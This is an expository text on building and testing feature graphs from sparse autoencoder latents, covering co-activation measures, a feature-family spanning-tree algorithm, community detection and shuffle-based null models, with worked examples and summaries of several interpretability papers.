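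Bhalla and colleagues looked for latents in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that jointly represent a continuous quantity, such as temperature or the day of the week. When each latent covers a different stretch of the quantity, the latents seldom fire together and their couplings are strongly negative. A graph that keeps only positive relations would therefore separate them, even though they represent the same quantity. When the same few latents fire for every value, the couplings are mostly positive. The autoencoders they examined fell between these two cases, with overlapping latents and couplings of both signs.

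Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on colours, days and temperature, using the three most relevant latents for each. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the three groups most clearly, while decoder cosine and the correlation of activation strengths failed to separate them. This supports measuring co-activation, but nine latents from three clearly different subjects are an easy test, and Bhalla and colleagues regard grouping latents after training as an unreliable workaround. Negative couplings are also harder to detect with document embeddings, because two latents must be expected to co-occur fairly often by chance before their failure to do so is noticeable. Bhalla and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens, whereas the astrophysics and machine-learning collections contain only a few hundred thousand abstracts.

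### Competition for the k places

TopK itself creates some dependence between latents, because whether a latent fires depends on how its pre-activation ranks among all the others. As *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) explains, this means at most k latents can fire together.

Suppose k = 2 and an abstract has pre-activations of 0.5 for galaxies, 0.3 for spectroscopy and 0.2 for dust. Only the two largest fire, so the dust latent doesn't, but it would in an otherwise identical abstract without the spectroscopy. Over many such abstracts, dust and spectroscopy seem negatively correlated, although the pre-activation for dust is the same in both cases.

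This effect is smaller on average when more latents fire on each document. If exactly k of n equally common latents fire on each document and are otherwise unrelated, two of them fire together (k − 1)n / (k(n − 1)) times as often as they would if they were independent. For large n this ratio is about 1 − 1/k, so the shortfall is about 25 per cent with k = 4, 6 per cent with k = 16 and less than 1 per cent with k = 128.

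The effect is uneven, though an average of 6 per cent would not matter for most graphs. Latents with weak activations are displaced first, while those with strong activations are barely affected. Because the number of active latents is fixed, the covariances of one latent with all the others must also add up to exactly minus its own variance. A latent with many positive relations must therefore have negative ones to offset them, even if no subject in the collection excludes another.

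A fixed threshold, like the one *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses after training, removes this competition. For an existing TopK autoencoder, one can apply a threshold to the stored pre-activations and recompute the counts. If a negative relation disappears, the competition probably caused it. However, the encoder was still trained with TopK, and an autoencoder trained without it might learn different latents.

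### Corpus, embedding model or autoencoder

Two latents can be related for three reasons. The corpus may contain many documents that cover both latents' subjects. The embedding model may represent the two subjects similarly even when no document covers both, as seems to happen with luminous blue variables and Lyman break galaxies, whose abbreviations look alike. The autoencoder may also have produced the relation by splitting a feature or mixing correlated ones.

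The autoencoder can also hide a relation. Absorption lowers the measured co-activation of a broad latent and a narrow one. It does not require an L1 penalty, since *A is for Absorption* (2024) also found it with BatchTopK, on 12 artificial orthogonal features. Features that co-occur too often may not get separate latents at all, in which case no edge can be drawn between them. In the experiments of *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), training clearly recovered the features only while their co-occurrence stayed below a threshold.

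Changing one component at a time helps to find the origin:

| What changes | What stays the same | Likely origin if the relation disappears |
|---|---|---|
| The documents | Embedding model and autoencoder | Corpus |
| The autoencoder, with a new seed, n or k | Documents and embedding model | Autoencoder |
| The embedding model, with a new autoencoder | Documents | Embedding model or autoencoder |

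The easiest test is to run the same autoencoder on another corpus. If latents for exoplanets and for machine learning fire together often in recent abstracts but only at the chance rate in abstracts from the 1990s, the relation reflects what astronomers were writing about. If the relation appears in both corpora, it may come from the embedding model, the autoencoder, or a regularity that the corpora share. Both latents also have to fire often enough in the second corpus for the comparison to be informative.

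O'Neill and colleagues did not run this test. They trained a separate autoencoder on each of their two collections, so comparing the dictionaries changes both the corpus and the autoencoder. Running the astrophysics autoencoder on the machine-learning abstracts would change only the corpus, though most astrophysics latents would rarely fire on them.

Retraining requires matching latents between runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) pairs them one to one and counts a latent as shared only if both its encoder row and its decoder direction have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its partner's. The latents fell into two distinct groups by similarity, close matches and "orphans" with no real counterpart. An edge can be checked in the second run only if both of its latents are shared. If it is missing from the second graph because one of them is an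 orphan, that doesn't show that the subjects are unrelated.

To bypass both networks, a person or a language model can also read a sample of documents and record which of the two subjects each contains. If the subjects appear together in these records too, the relation exists in the corpus.

### Finding correlated concepts in a corpus

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, checked the relations they found by reading documents directly. They wanted to find unexpected correlations in text collections, so they treated the corpus as the object of study rather than a source of error.

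They use a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, instead of an embedding model. They run each document through it without generating text, and apply an existing autoencoder with 65,536 latents to its internal activations at every token. They keep each latent's highest activation in the document, which gives one sparse vector per document, and convert that vector to ones and zeros before counting pairs of latents. The number of active latents in a whole document isn't limited to k, so competition between latents matters less than in a TopK autoencoder on embeddings. But a longer document has more chances to activate any given latent, so differences in length can make unrelated latents occur together.

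Jiang and colleagues considered two measures, NPMI and the larger of the two conditional rates (the overlap coefficient). They chose NPMI mainly because so many pairs had a high conditional rate that it was hard to set a cut-off. To exclude obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", they kept only those whose labels had dissimilar meanings. In their main tests, a pair needed an NPMI above 0.6 and a label similarity below 0.2.

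Latents A and B would fail this test even if B never fired without A, because their NPMI cannot exceed 0.5. The cut-off suits a search for surprising pairs of similar frequency, but it would discard many of the links between broad and narrow subjects that a feature graph is meant to show.

To test whether the method finds real correlations, the researchers added ten artificial texts to 990 from the Pile. In three versions of the test, the added texts were Croatian with many emojis, explanations of baseball rules in slang, or arguments for conservative economics in an academic tone. The method recovered all three combinations. A language model that read the same collection and listed correlations found them only some of the time, and its answers changed with the order of the documents. In a larger test, where Croatian texts made up 0.5 per cent of 10,000 documents, the language model detected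 the emojis in two of ten batches.

On real collections, a language model relabelled the latents and judged which documents contained each concept. Jiang and colleagues then recomputed NPMI from these judgements. The pairs found by the autoencoder generally scored higher than those proposed by a language model or an older topic model. No document in the sample contained both criticism of media bias and Russian interference in elections, a pair that the language model had proposed.

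In 5,000 internet comments, latents for offensive language fired together with latents for race, gender and religion. In the Pile, question-and-answer latents fired with software latents because the corpus contains discussions in the style of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Biography latents fired with latents for category lists because Wikipedia articles include category tags. Neither pairing in the Pile shows that the concepts are related in general, and both would probably weaken in a corpus without text from these sources.

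Some pairs were artefacts in which the two latents coincided because they fired on the same or neighbouring words. This usually meant that their labels were poor and both tracked one concept. Jiang and colleagues filter out these pairs by position. This filter doesn't work for an autoencoder on document embeddings, because its latents have no position in the text.

The most thoroughly tested relation comes from the training data of Tulu-3, a language model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B. Among 10,000 training examples, latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts coincided with a latent for hope in the responses, because many solutions to mathematics problems ended with "I hope it is correct". The model that generated the data had received this phrase as a formatting instruction. Jiang and colleagues then gave Tulu-3 new prompts and found that it had learned to use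 the phrase, most often for problems with several parts and a named character. It also used the phrase on some coding questions, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a different fine-tuned version of the same base model, never did.

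## Building a feature graph and reading it

A dictionary of 3,072 latents contains about 4.7 million pairs, too many for anyone to read, so a feature graph keeps only the strongest relations. Its nodes are latents, and each edge represents one measured relation, such as the share of one latent's documents on which another latent also fires. The rule for choosing which edges to keep can affect the graph as much as the data do.

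O'Neill and colleagues built such graphs from their astrophysics and machine-learning abstracts to look for feature families, groups in which one broad parent feature fires together with several narrower children.

### The feature-family algorithm

The algorithm needs only the codes of all documents and the label scores of all latents:

1. Keep the latents whose labels scored at least 0.8 on both F1 and Pearson correlation.
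2. For each pair, count the documents on which both latents fire.
3. Divide this count by the number of documents on which one of the two latents fires, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
4. Set every value below 0.1 to zero.
5. Build a maximum spanning tree. One way is to go through the edges from strongest to weakest and add each one unless it would close a loop.
6. Turn each edge into an arrow from the more common latent to the rarer one.
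7. Start from each root, meaning a latent with no incoming arrow, and follow the arrows as far as they lead. The latents on the way form a family, and its branches form sub-families.
8. Remove the parents and return to step 5, for three rounds in all. Then treat two families as duplicates if their shared members make up more than 0.6 of their combined members.

Removing the parents lets narrower latents become parents in new families. O'Neill and colleagues chose three rounds because the number of new families fell steeply after that.

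Step 3 gives two values for each pair of latents, one for each choice of divisor, but a spanning tree needs a single weight per pair. O'Neill and colleagues do not say how they combine the two. Taking the larger value, which means dividing by the rarer latent's count, fits their description of children that fire mostly alongside their parent.

### A small worked example

Imagine 10,000 machine-learning abstracts and a latent for transformers, the network design behind most language models, that fires on 1,000 of them. Four other latents have passed the label test:

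| Latent | Fires on | Shared with "transformers" | Share of its own documents | Share of the documents on transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Efficient attention | 150 | 120 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Time-series forecasting | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Bandit algorithms | 80 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

The threshold of 0.1 removes only the link to bandit algorithms because the divisor is the rarer latent's count. Dividing by the parent's count would also have removed the link to time-series forecasting.

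Suppose vision transformers and efficient attention also share 30 documents, while each of them shares 5 with forecasting. The 30 documents give a rate of 30/150 = 0.20, which passes the threshold, but the 5 documents give at most 0.05, which is too low. The spanning tree includes the two edges of 0.80 and the one of 0.60, but not the edge of 0.20, because "transformers" already connects its two ends. All three arrows start at "transformers", and the result is a family of four features.

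In the next round "transformers" is gone, so the 0.20 edge between vision transformers and efficient attention no longer closes a loop and is restored. It points from vision transformers to efficient attention only because the first latent fires more often, 200 times against 150. It does not mean that efficient attention is a kind of vision transformer. The new family shares two of four members with the old one, an overlap of 0.5, so both stay.

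### The families in the two collections

To test a family, O'Neill and colleagues had GPT-4o write one description from the members' labels and then predict which abstracts would activate the family. They call a family clean if its description reaches 0.8 on both F1 and correlation.

They also measured structure in two ways. The parent-child ratio compares how often children fire with their parent to how often they fire with each other. For the block ratios, they reordered the latents so that each family formed a block along the diagonal of the co-activation matrix, then divided the average value inside the blocks by the average outside. They did the same with activation similarity.

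| Collection, k and n | Size | F1 | Correlation | Parent-child ratio | Block ratio, co-activation | Block ratio, activation similarity | Latents in clean families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics, 16 and 3,072 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 10.99 | 5.13 | 5.47 | 36% |
| Astrophysics, 32 and 6,144 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 11.75 | 4.72 | 5.87 | 31% |
| Astrophysics, 64 and 9,216 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 6.87 | 2.00 | 3.05 | 24% |
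| Machine learning, 16 and 3,072 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 2.44 | 8.35 | 0.89 | 23% |
| Machine learning, 32 and 6,144 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 3.50 | 7.33 | 1.07 | 30% |
| Machine learning, 64 and 9,216 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 1.78 | 2.57 | 41% |

Every member of these families has its own label that scored at least 0.8, but the typical family description reaches a correlation of only 0.59 to 0.76. A shared description therefore fits less well than the separate labels. O'Neill and colleagues say the low-quality families appear to be mostly spurious. The share of latents in clean families falls with dictionary size in astrophysics and rises in machine learning, so it is not a clear guide to which size to use.

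A parent that is more common than its children gets a high parent-child ratio even without a hierarchy, so a ratio of 11 is not strong evidence of one on its own. In the worked example, "transformers" shares an average of 113 documents with each child, and two children share an average of 13, for a ratio of 8.5. If all four latents fired independently at the same rates, the averages would be 15 and 2.2, and the ratio would still be 6.9. O'Neill and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.22) between this ratio and how well a family's description works.

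The low ratios are more informative. The children in a family are expected to fire with their parent but rarely with each other. In the largest machine-learning dictionary, children fire together nearly as often as they fire with the parent, so the typical family there doesn't fit this pattern.

The block ratios for co-activation are partly circular. The algorithm puts latents in the same family because they fire together, so the blocks will have high co-activation ratios even if some of the shared documents are coincidences. Activation similarity is a slightly more independent check, since it also depends on how strongly the latents fire. The two machine-learning dictionaries with the highest co-activation ratios in the table have activation similarity ratios of only 0.89 and 1.07. By this measure, latents in the same family are no more tightly connected than latents from different families.

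Scaling may explain some of the disagreement. The algorithm divides co-activation counts by firing counts, whereas activation similarity is a raw sum that a few very common latents can dominate. Testing this would require comparing both matrices on the same scale.

### What the tree and the threshold impose

A spanning tree is a tree whatever the data look like. If 100 latents are connected at all, the algorithm returns exactly 99 edges and no loops. Twelve latents for the months of the year might form a ring, each firing most often with its two neighbours. The spanning tree would cut the ring at its weakest link and leave a chain, and step 6 would then point the arrows from the more common months to the rarer ones. The result would look like a hierarchy, although no month is broader than another. (Later methods learn the hierarchy during training, and some of them allow a latent several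 parents.)

A conditional rate does not correct for how common the parent is, so a latent that fires on 20 per cent of all documents passes the threshold of 0.1 with almost every other latent. Even "transformers", at 10 per cent, is borderline. An unrelated latent that fires on 80 documents would share 8 of them with it on average, a rate of 0.10, and would pass about half the time. But for a parent that fires on 0.5 per cent of documents, the threshold is 20 times the chance rate.

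One very common latent can change a whole family. For instance, we could add to the example a latent called "experimental comparison" that fires on 2,000 documents and is unrelated to the other latents. By chance, it shares 210 documents with "transformers" and 16 with "bandit algorithms", for rates of 0.21 and 0.20, and its rate with every other latent is at most 0.20. It then becomes the root of a single family of six that includes "bandit algorithms", which the threshold had just removed.

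Suppose the algorithm now removes only this root. The next round recovers the correct family of four. Its overlap with the family of six is 4/6, or 0.67, so the algorithm treats the two as duplicates. O'Neill and colleagues do not say which duplicate they keep.

The dictionaries in the table must have few such common latents, because their average latent fires on less than 1 per cent of abstracts. But arrows run from common to rare latents, so these few are the most likely roots. Dividing the conditional rate by the chance rate would remove this bias, and comparison with a null model can then show which of the remaining edges exceed chance.

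The label filter also affects the graph. A label that is right on 80 per cent of abstracts fails the six-abstract test about a third of the time. If "transformers" failed, the only family left in the example would be vision transformers and efficient attention. A parent may therefore be missing only because its label failed the test by chance.

### Clusters with a hub

*Compositionality and Ambiguity* (Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, 2024) builds a graph without a spanning tree from the latents of two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b. They counted co-activations on single tokens and scored each pair by Jaccard similarity, so that one latent would not be linked to another merely because it fires wherever the other does. They then raised the cut-off until the largest connected group had at most 200 latents. Each remaining group is a cluster and may contain loops.

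In the transformer example, the Jaccard similarity with the parent is 0.15 for vision transformers, 0.12 for efficient attention and 0.06 for forecasting. The two siblings that share 30 documents have a similarity of 0.09. A cut-off of 0.08 would therefore keep the link between these siblings and drop the one between forecasting and the parent, whereas the spanning tree does the opposite.

Because the cut-off depends on the size of the largest group, a single large clump can shift it substantially. In Gemma, many latents fired together on the special token that opens each text, which pushed the cut-off very high until Clarke and colleagues excluded such tokens. Boilerplate could have the same effect in a document collection, for instance if thousands of reports end with the same legal notice.

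Most latents were isolated. A small fraction formed clusters whose members fired together more often than they would if they fired independently. These clusters became smaller and fewer as the dictionaries grew. Many consisted of a hub connected to several spokes, as feature families do.

But these hubs were often not broader concepts. In one cluster from GPT-2, the seven spokes are the days of the week. The hub looks like a second latent for "Tuesday" on its own, but together with any of the spokes it marks that the word has no space before it. In another cluster, the hub separates British from American spelling. An arrow from hub to spoke meaning "more general than" would be wrong in both cases, and a label based on the hub's strongest examples would not reveal its role.

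Clarke and colleagues also show that a cluster can lack an obvious member. One Gemma cluster responds to the number words from "two" to "ten" but not to "one". A latent for "one" exists, and its direction is the closest of all to a direction they trained to detect number words, but it rarely fires with the others, which they suspect is due to feature absorption. A missing edge is therefore weak evidence that two latents are unrelated.

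### A graph of a biology textbook

Many latents track punctuation, formatting or general turns of phrase, and these can dominate a graph. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) therefore choose the nodes before drawing any edges. They ran an introductory biology textbook through a Gemma 2 language model and used existing autoencoders with about 65,000 latents per layer. They added a history textbook and a geology textbook for contrast.

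Their filter first ranks latents by how much more they fire on the biology book than on the other two, and by how concentrated their firing is in particular subchapters, then keeps the top 30,000. A language model then checks each candidate against sample sentences to test whether the concept is present, belongs to biology, and is distinctive.

They count co-activations only after this step. A latent counts as present in a sentence if its highest activation there passes a threshold set for that latent. It counts as present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it is present in any sentence there. They compute Jaccard similarities between latents at each level and keep each latent's strongest neighbours.

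To compare the graph with something outside it, they assigned each latent to the textbook chapter in which it mainly occurs. The table shows the share of total edge weight that joins latents from the same chapter, and the average distance between latents from the same chapter divided by the average distance between latents from different chapters.

| Unit for counting co-activations | Edge weight within chapters | Distance within chapters, relative to between |
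|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 87% | 0.83 |
| Paragraph | 81% | 0.78 |
| Subchapter | 58% | 0.85 |
| Chapter | 23% | 0.98 |

The graph depends heavily on the unit of text in which two latents must both fire to count as co-active. When the unit is a chapter, most of the edge weight joins latents that belong to different chapters. With document embeddings, the unit is the document. An abstract is close to a paragraph, and the textbook graph works well at that scale, but embeddings of whole reports or books would probably give graphs more like the one in the bottom row.

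The test is not fully independent of the chapters, because the filtering used chapter statistics. The shortlist favoured latents that concentrate in a few subchapters, and the language model was given chapter titles when judging the candidates. Latents that fire evenly throughout the book were less likely to reach the graph, so the filtering itself raises the share of edges within chapters. Winnicki and colleagues acknowledge that the filter uses these statistics, but point out that neither the layout nor the clustering uses chapter labels. A fairer test would repeat the filtering without any chapter information. The effect is also smaller in the distances than in the edge weights. Latents from the same chapter are only 17 to 22 per cent closer at the two best levels.

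They also label each edge by giving a language model sentences on which both latents fire and sentences on which only one does, then having it generate a short phrase for the relation. One edge joined a latent labelled "yellow" to one for national parks, and the shared sentences were mostly about Yellowstone. One could apply this step directly to document embeddings, using abstracts instead of sentences. It would be an easy way to catch false links such as the one between luminous blue variables and Lyman break galaxies.

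Another graph connects latents in layer 20 of the model to latents in layer 21 through a transcoder, a sparse network that predicts what one layer passes on to the next. An edge gets weight on a sentence only if the source latent fires, a transcoder unit that responds to the source latent's direction fires, and that unit pushes towards a target latent that also fires. Winnicki and colleagues don't claim that these edges are the unique causes of what the model does. This kind of graph can't be built from finished embeddings, because they have no next layer.

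### Communities

Community detection divides a graph into groups without assuming a hierarchy. The usual methods, called Louvain and Leiden, look for the grouping with the highest modularity. Up to a constant factor, each pair of latents in the same group contributes

w_ij − γ·s_i·s_j / (2m)

to the modularity. Here w_ij is the weight of the edge between them (zero if there is none), s_i is the sum of all edge weights at latent i, and m is the total edge weight of the graph. The subtracted term, with γ = 1, is the weight one would expect if edges joined latents at random in proportion to their totals. A group therefore scores well only if its members are more strongly connected than their totals predict.

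The user chooses the constant γ, called the resolution, and different values can produce different groups from the same documents. In the transformer family, the original edges are 0.80, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.20, so m = 2.4. Including forecasting in the group changes the score by 0.60 − 0.525γ. With γ = 1 this change is positive, so forecasting belongs to the group. With γ = 1.2 it is negative, so forecasting becomes a group of its own.

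*ISBC* (2026) shows the same dependence on real text embeddings. It converts the embeddings of 127,600 documents into codes of 16 bits, separately for five encoders, and matches the bits between every two encoders. The matching uses normalised mutual information,

NMI(U, V) = 2·I(U; V) / (H(U) + H(V))

where I measures how much one bit reveals about the other and H measures how unpredictable each bit is. The graph has 80 nodes and 160 edges. At the standard setting it contains 11 communities and two unattached bits. Lowering the resolution to 0.5 gives 10 communities, raising it to 2 gives 15, and at 8 the total of communities and single bits has grown from 13 to 24.

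Ten of the 11 communities contain bits from all five encoders, which suggests that different encoders divide these documents in similar ways. However, the matching gives every bit exactly one partner in each other encoder, even when the match is poor, which favours communities that span all five. The bits are also not latents of a sparse autoencoder, so the result supports feature graphs only indirectly.

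Another drawback of normalised mutual information for building graphs is that, unlike the pointwise version, it gives a high score to any dependence, even between latents that never fire together. Two latents that each fire on half the documents but never on the same one get the maximum score of 1. In *ISBC*, 51 of the 160 matches were negative dependences. *ISBC* recorded the sign separately and found that every negative edge ran between communities. This is less of a problem with sparse latents, because two rare latents that never fire together have low mutual information.

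In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict what a language model will learn from preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected response. Single latents were too narrow for this because one behaviour is often split across several, so the researchers clustered latents that tend to fire together.

They then predicted how much each cluster's activity in the model's responses would change after training, and compared this with the actual change. Predictions based on the whole dataset explained about 90 per cent of the variation between clusters, and those for particular kinds of prompt explained 58 per cent. This test is more demanding than checking whether the clusters look sensible, but it tests the whole procedure rather than the clustering alone. Other groupings of the same latents might predict the changes just as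 well.

Decoder directions can also supply the edges. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) links each of the 65,536 directions in an autoencoder for the language model Mistral 7B to its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and treats every connected group as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 directions. They included rings for the days of the week and the months of the year.

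O'Neill and colleagues checked whether their feature families have such shapes. For each family, they kept only its own latents in the codes and plotted the principal components. They found no rings. Documents on which only one member fires lie along straight lines, as expected if a family is a set of separate subjects rather than positions on one continuous scale.

A graph can also describe a single latent. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) builds a small graph for each latent, showing which tokens occur together where the latent fires, and groups 2,048 latents by the similarity of these graphs. The groups roughly separated punctuation, code and ordinary language, as judged by heuristic labels for token type.

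### Graphs across layers

O'Neill and colleagues used firing counts to set the direction of each arrow in their graph. When latents come from successive layers of a network, the order of computation is a better basis for direction. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, linked the latents of neighbouring layers in GPT-2 Small. With 24,576 latents in each of 12 layers, the graph has about 300,000 nodes and 6 billion possible edges. They measured correlation, Jaccard similarity and two conditional rates, which they call sufficiency (how often the later latent fires when the earlier one does) and necessity (how often the earlier latent fires when the later one does).

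Some features pass through many layers almost unchanged. One chain of latents for panic runs through the first six layers with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. The labels along the chain vary much more than the latents, from the word "panic" to a general sense of urgency or crisis. Balcells and colleagues used such mismatches between neighbouring latents' labels to find wrong labels. The same check should work on embeddings by comparing the labels of matched latents from two training runs.

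Other latents look like logical combinations. A latent for Estonia fires almost only when two latents in the previous layer fire, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Both have a necessity of at least 0.999. Balcells and colleagues say this resembles an AND gate. High necessity alone does not establish an AND gate, because the two earlier latents might often fire together without the later one.

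They warn against relying on pairs with fewer than about ten co-activations, whose correlations may be spurious. Even with 10 million tokens, 86 per cent of the pairs between two of the layers fired together ten times or fewer. Collections of abstracts are far smaller, and the family algorithm sets no minimum number of co-activations, so a latent that fires on 50 abstracts can become a child by sharing five of them with its parent.

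An edge from a latent in an earlier layer to one in a later layer doesn't prove that the first influences the second. When Balcells and colleagues switched off earlier latents, the effect on later latents was only weakly related to the correlation between the earlier and later ones. They regard their graph as primarily correlational.

### Reading the drawing

O'Neill and colleagues published their feature families in an online viewer called SAErch.ai, which shows each family as a table and as a drawing. The table lists the members, their label scores, and how often each child fires with the parent. In the drawing, larger nodes fire on more abstracts, more intensely coloured nodes have labels with a higher correlation score, and arrows point from more common to rarer latents. Hovering over a node shows its name and firing rate.

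A large, intensely coloured node is therefore common and well labelled, but not necessarily important. Differences in colour within a family mean little, because every member has already scored at least 0.8 on a test with six abstracts. For each latent, the viewer also shows the five abstracts that activate it most strongly, a histogram of its activations, and the latents that fire with it most often. These are better evidence for an edge than the drawing is.

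Other drawings use the same visual elements for different things:

| Drawing | Colour of a node | Edge | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | Label score | Arrow from more common to rarer latent | No stated meaning |
| Clarke and colleagues | Firing rate, or activation on one example | Thicker for higher Jaccard similarity | No stated meaning |
| Balcells and colleagues | Community | Jaccard similarity above 0.1 | Row shows the layer |
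| Winnicki and colleagues, chapter maps | Activation in one chapter | Jaccard similarity between strong neighbours | The same for every chapter |

Of these, position is the easiest to misread. Graph-drawing programs typically pull connected nodes together and push all others apart. They often start from random positions, so a second run can draw the same graph differently. The distance between two nodes depends on the edges the algorithm kept, not directly on the documents the nodes share. In the transformer family, the spanning tree has deleted the edge between vision transformers and efficient attention, so nothing pulls them together. The drawing may place vision transformers closer to forecasting, with which they share 5 documents, than to efficient attention, with which they share 30.

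In an example from real data, Clarke and colleagues plotted the principal components of the activations in the weekday cluster, and the days formed a ring in calendar order. But in the drawing of the co-activation graph, the seven weekday latents surround their hub in an order unrelated to the calendar.

Winnicki and colleagues avoid part of the problem by computing the layout once and colouring the same map separately for each chapter, so differences between chapters' maps cannot come from the layout. The map still depends on which latents passed the filter and which edges were kept, so a gap between two regions may reflect those choices rather than a division in the subject.

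## Testing whether the edges are real

A feature graph looks equally convincing whether its edges reflect patterns in the texts or chance. Comparing the edges with those expected by chance is a sensible first check because it takes little compute and removes many false edges. The next checks are whether the remaining edges reappear in other samples of documents and whether they agree with what people already know about the subject.

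### Millions of comparisons

The smallest astrophysics dictionary of O'Neill and colleagues has 3,072 latents, which form about 4.7 million pairs to test. If a test wrongly accepts 0.1 per cent of unrelated pairs, it produces about 4,700 false edges, more than the 3,071 edges in a spanning tree over all the latents.

Two typical latents in this dictionary, each firing on about 520 of 272,000 abstracts, would share about one abstract by chance. Even five shared abstracts are not good evidence of a relation, because if all 3,072 latents were this common and none were related, about 17,000 pairs would share at least five by chance. About 2,800 pairs would share at least six, and about 50 at least eight.

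The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For a 5 per cent risk of even one false edge, a pair would need a p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if the two latents are unrelated) of about one in 100 million. This discards many real edges. Most people who build a graph can accept a few false edges if they know roughly how many there are, and false-discovery control provides this. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values of all m pairs from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

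p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ q · i / m

where i is its place in the list and q is the share of false edges one will accept. It keeps that pair and every pair before it. Suppose 20,000 of the 4.7 million pairs have a p-value of at most 0.0002. Chance alone would produce about 940 such pairs, or 4.7 per cent of the 20,000, so all of them pass at q = 0.05. If only 1,000 pairs had p-values that low, nearly all of them could be due to chance, and the same cut-off would be useless.

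The procedure controls the average share of false edges but does not show which edges are false. Its guarantee also depends on how the tests are related, and these tests overlap because each latent is in 3,071 pairs. Shuffled data give a more direct estimate of how many edges would appear by chance.

Two typical latents must share 52 abstracts to reach O'Neill and colleagues' cut-off, a conditional rate of 0.1, while chance predicts one. The cut-off is therefore strict for typical latents, and the false edges come from very common parents and very rare children. In a dictionary with k = 16, for example, a latent that fires on 10 abstracts shares each of them with 15 other latents, so it shares at least one abstract with up to 150 latents. One shared abstract out of 10 gives a rate of 0.1, which is enough for an edge even if their subjects are unrelated. Requiring a minimum number of shared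 abstracts removes most of these edges.

### Two ways to shuffle

A null model is artificial data in which the relation under test has been removed. The simplest one shuffles each latent's activations across the documents, separately for every latent. Each latent still fires as often and as strongly as before, but on random documents. One then rebuilds the graph from the shuffled codes and counts its edges. If the real data give 10,000 edges above some cut-off and the shuffled data give 500, about 5 per cent of the edges found in the real data are probably false.

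This shuffle produces codes that a TopK autoencoder could never produce. With k = 16, every real abstract has 16 active latents. Shuffled abstracts also average 16, but the number varies with a standard deviation of almost 4. Because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of active latents, this variation raises the average from 120 pairs per abstract to almost 128. The null model therefore predicts too many shared abstracts. For two unrelated latents that each fire on a tenth of the 272,000 abstracts, the shuffle predicts about 2,720 shared abstracts, but the limit of 16 active latents lowers the real number by roughly 150. That is about three standard deviations, so the latents would seem to co-occur less often than chance.

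A stricter shuffle also keeps the number of active latents in each document, by swapping latents between documents. For example, if one abstract activates the latent for dust but not the one for spectroscopy, and another activates spectroscopy but not dust, a swap gives the first abstract spectroscopy and the second dust. Each latent still fires on the same number of abstracts, and each abstract still has 16 active latents. The collection has about 4.4 million active entries, so it takes millions of random swaps to remove the original pattern. This shuffle is the better comparison for TopK codes because it includes the average effect of competition among latents. It does not reproduce the way TopK displaces weakly active latents first, so a negative edge still needs checking against the stored pre-activations.

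An edge that beats either shuffle is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it may still be weak. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), a study of models trained on the gene activity of single cells, counts co-activations over about 4 million positions and keeps edges with p < 0.001 under a permutation null. With that much data, two latents that each fire on a tenth of the positions can pass this test with only about 1.4 per cent more shared positions than chance predicts. Edges should therefore have to meet a minimum strength as well as pass a significance test.

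Beating the shuffle also doesn't show where the relation comes from. The earlier latents for hot gas and gravitational lensing would pass easily, although they are related only through galaxy clusters. Shuffling only among the documents on galaxy clusters would show this, since the expected number of shared documents would then equal the real number. Shuffling within each publication year or source works the same way, if one suspects that years or sources link unrelated subjects.

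### Edges that reappear under resampling

A preliminary study of the language model Gemma 2 27B combines shuffling with resampling. It applies an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents to the model's layer 10 activations on random passages of web text. It finds edges by sparse regression of each latent on the others.

The method goes back to *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, which proves that a separate sparse regression for each variable can recover the graph of direct dependences. The proof assumes that the variables are jointly normal and that the graph has few edges. Latents are far from normal because they are almost always zero, and the Gemma study describes the result as an approximation.

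The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the correlations between latents, apply false-discovery control, and keep the strongest candidate neighbours of each latent.
2. Predict each latent from its candidates by sparse regression, and keep an edge only if each latent helps to predict the other.
3. Repeat this on 30 random samples, each time with a matched run on shuffled activations.
4. Count in how many samples each edge appears, and compare this with the shuffled runs.

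| Samples in which the edge appears | Edges found | Edges expected by chance | Estimated share of false edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 | below 0.01% |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 | 0 |

A graph from a single sample would have been almost useless. Requiring an edge to appear twice removes nearly all the false ones, because chance edges rarely repeat among about 8.6 billion possible pairs. If the 196,273 chance edges were equally likely to fall on any pair, only about two would appear twice, not 1,981. Some latents evidently get more false edges than others, probably because of how often or how strongly they fire. A shuffle preserves those properties, so it estimates chance edges better than a formula that treats all pairs alike.

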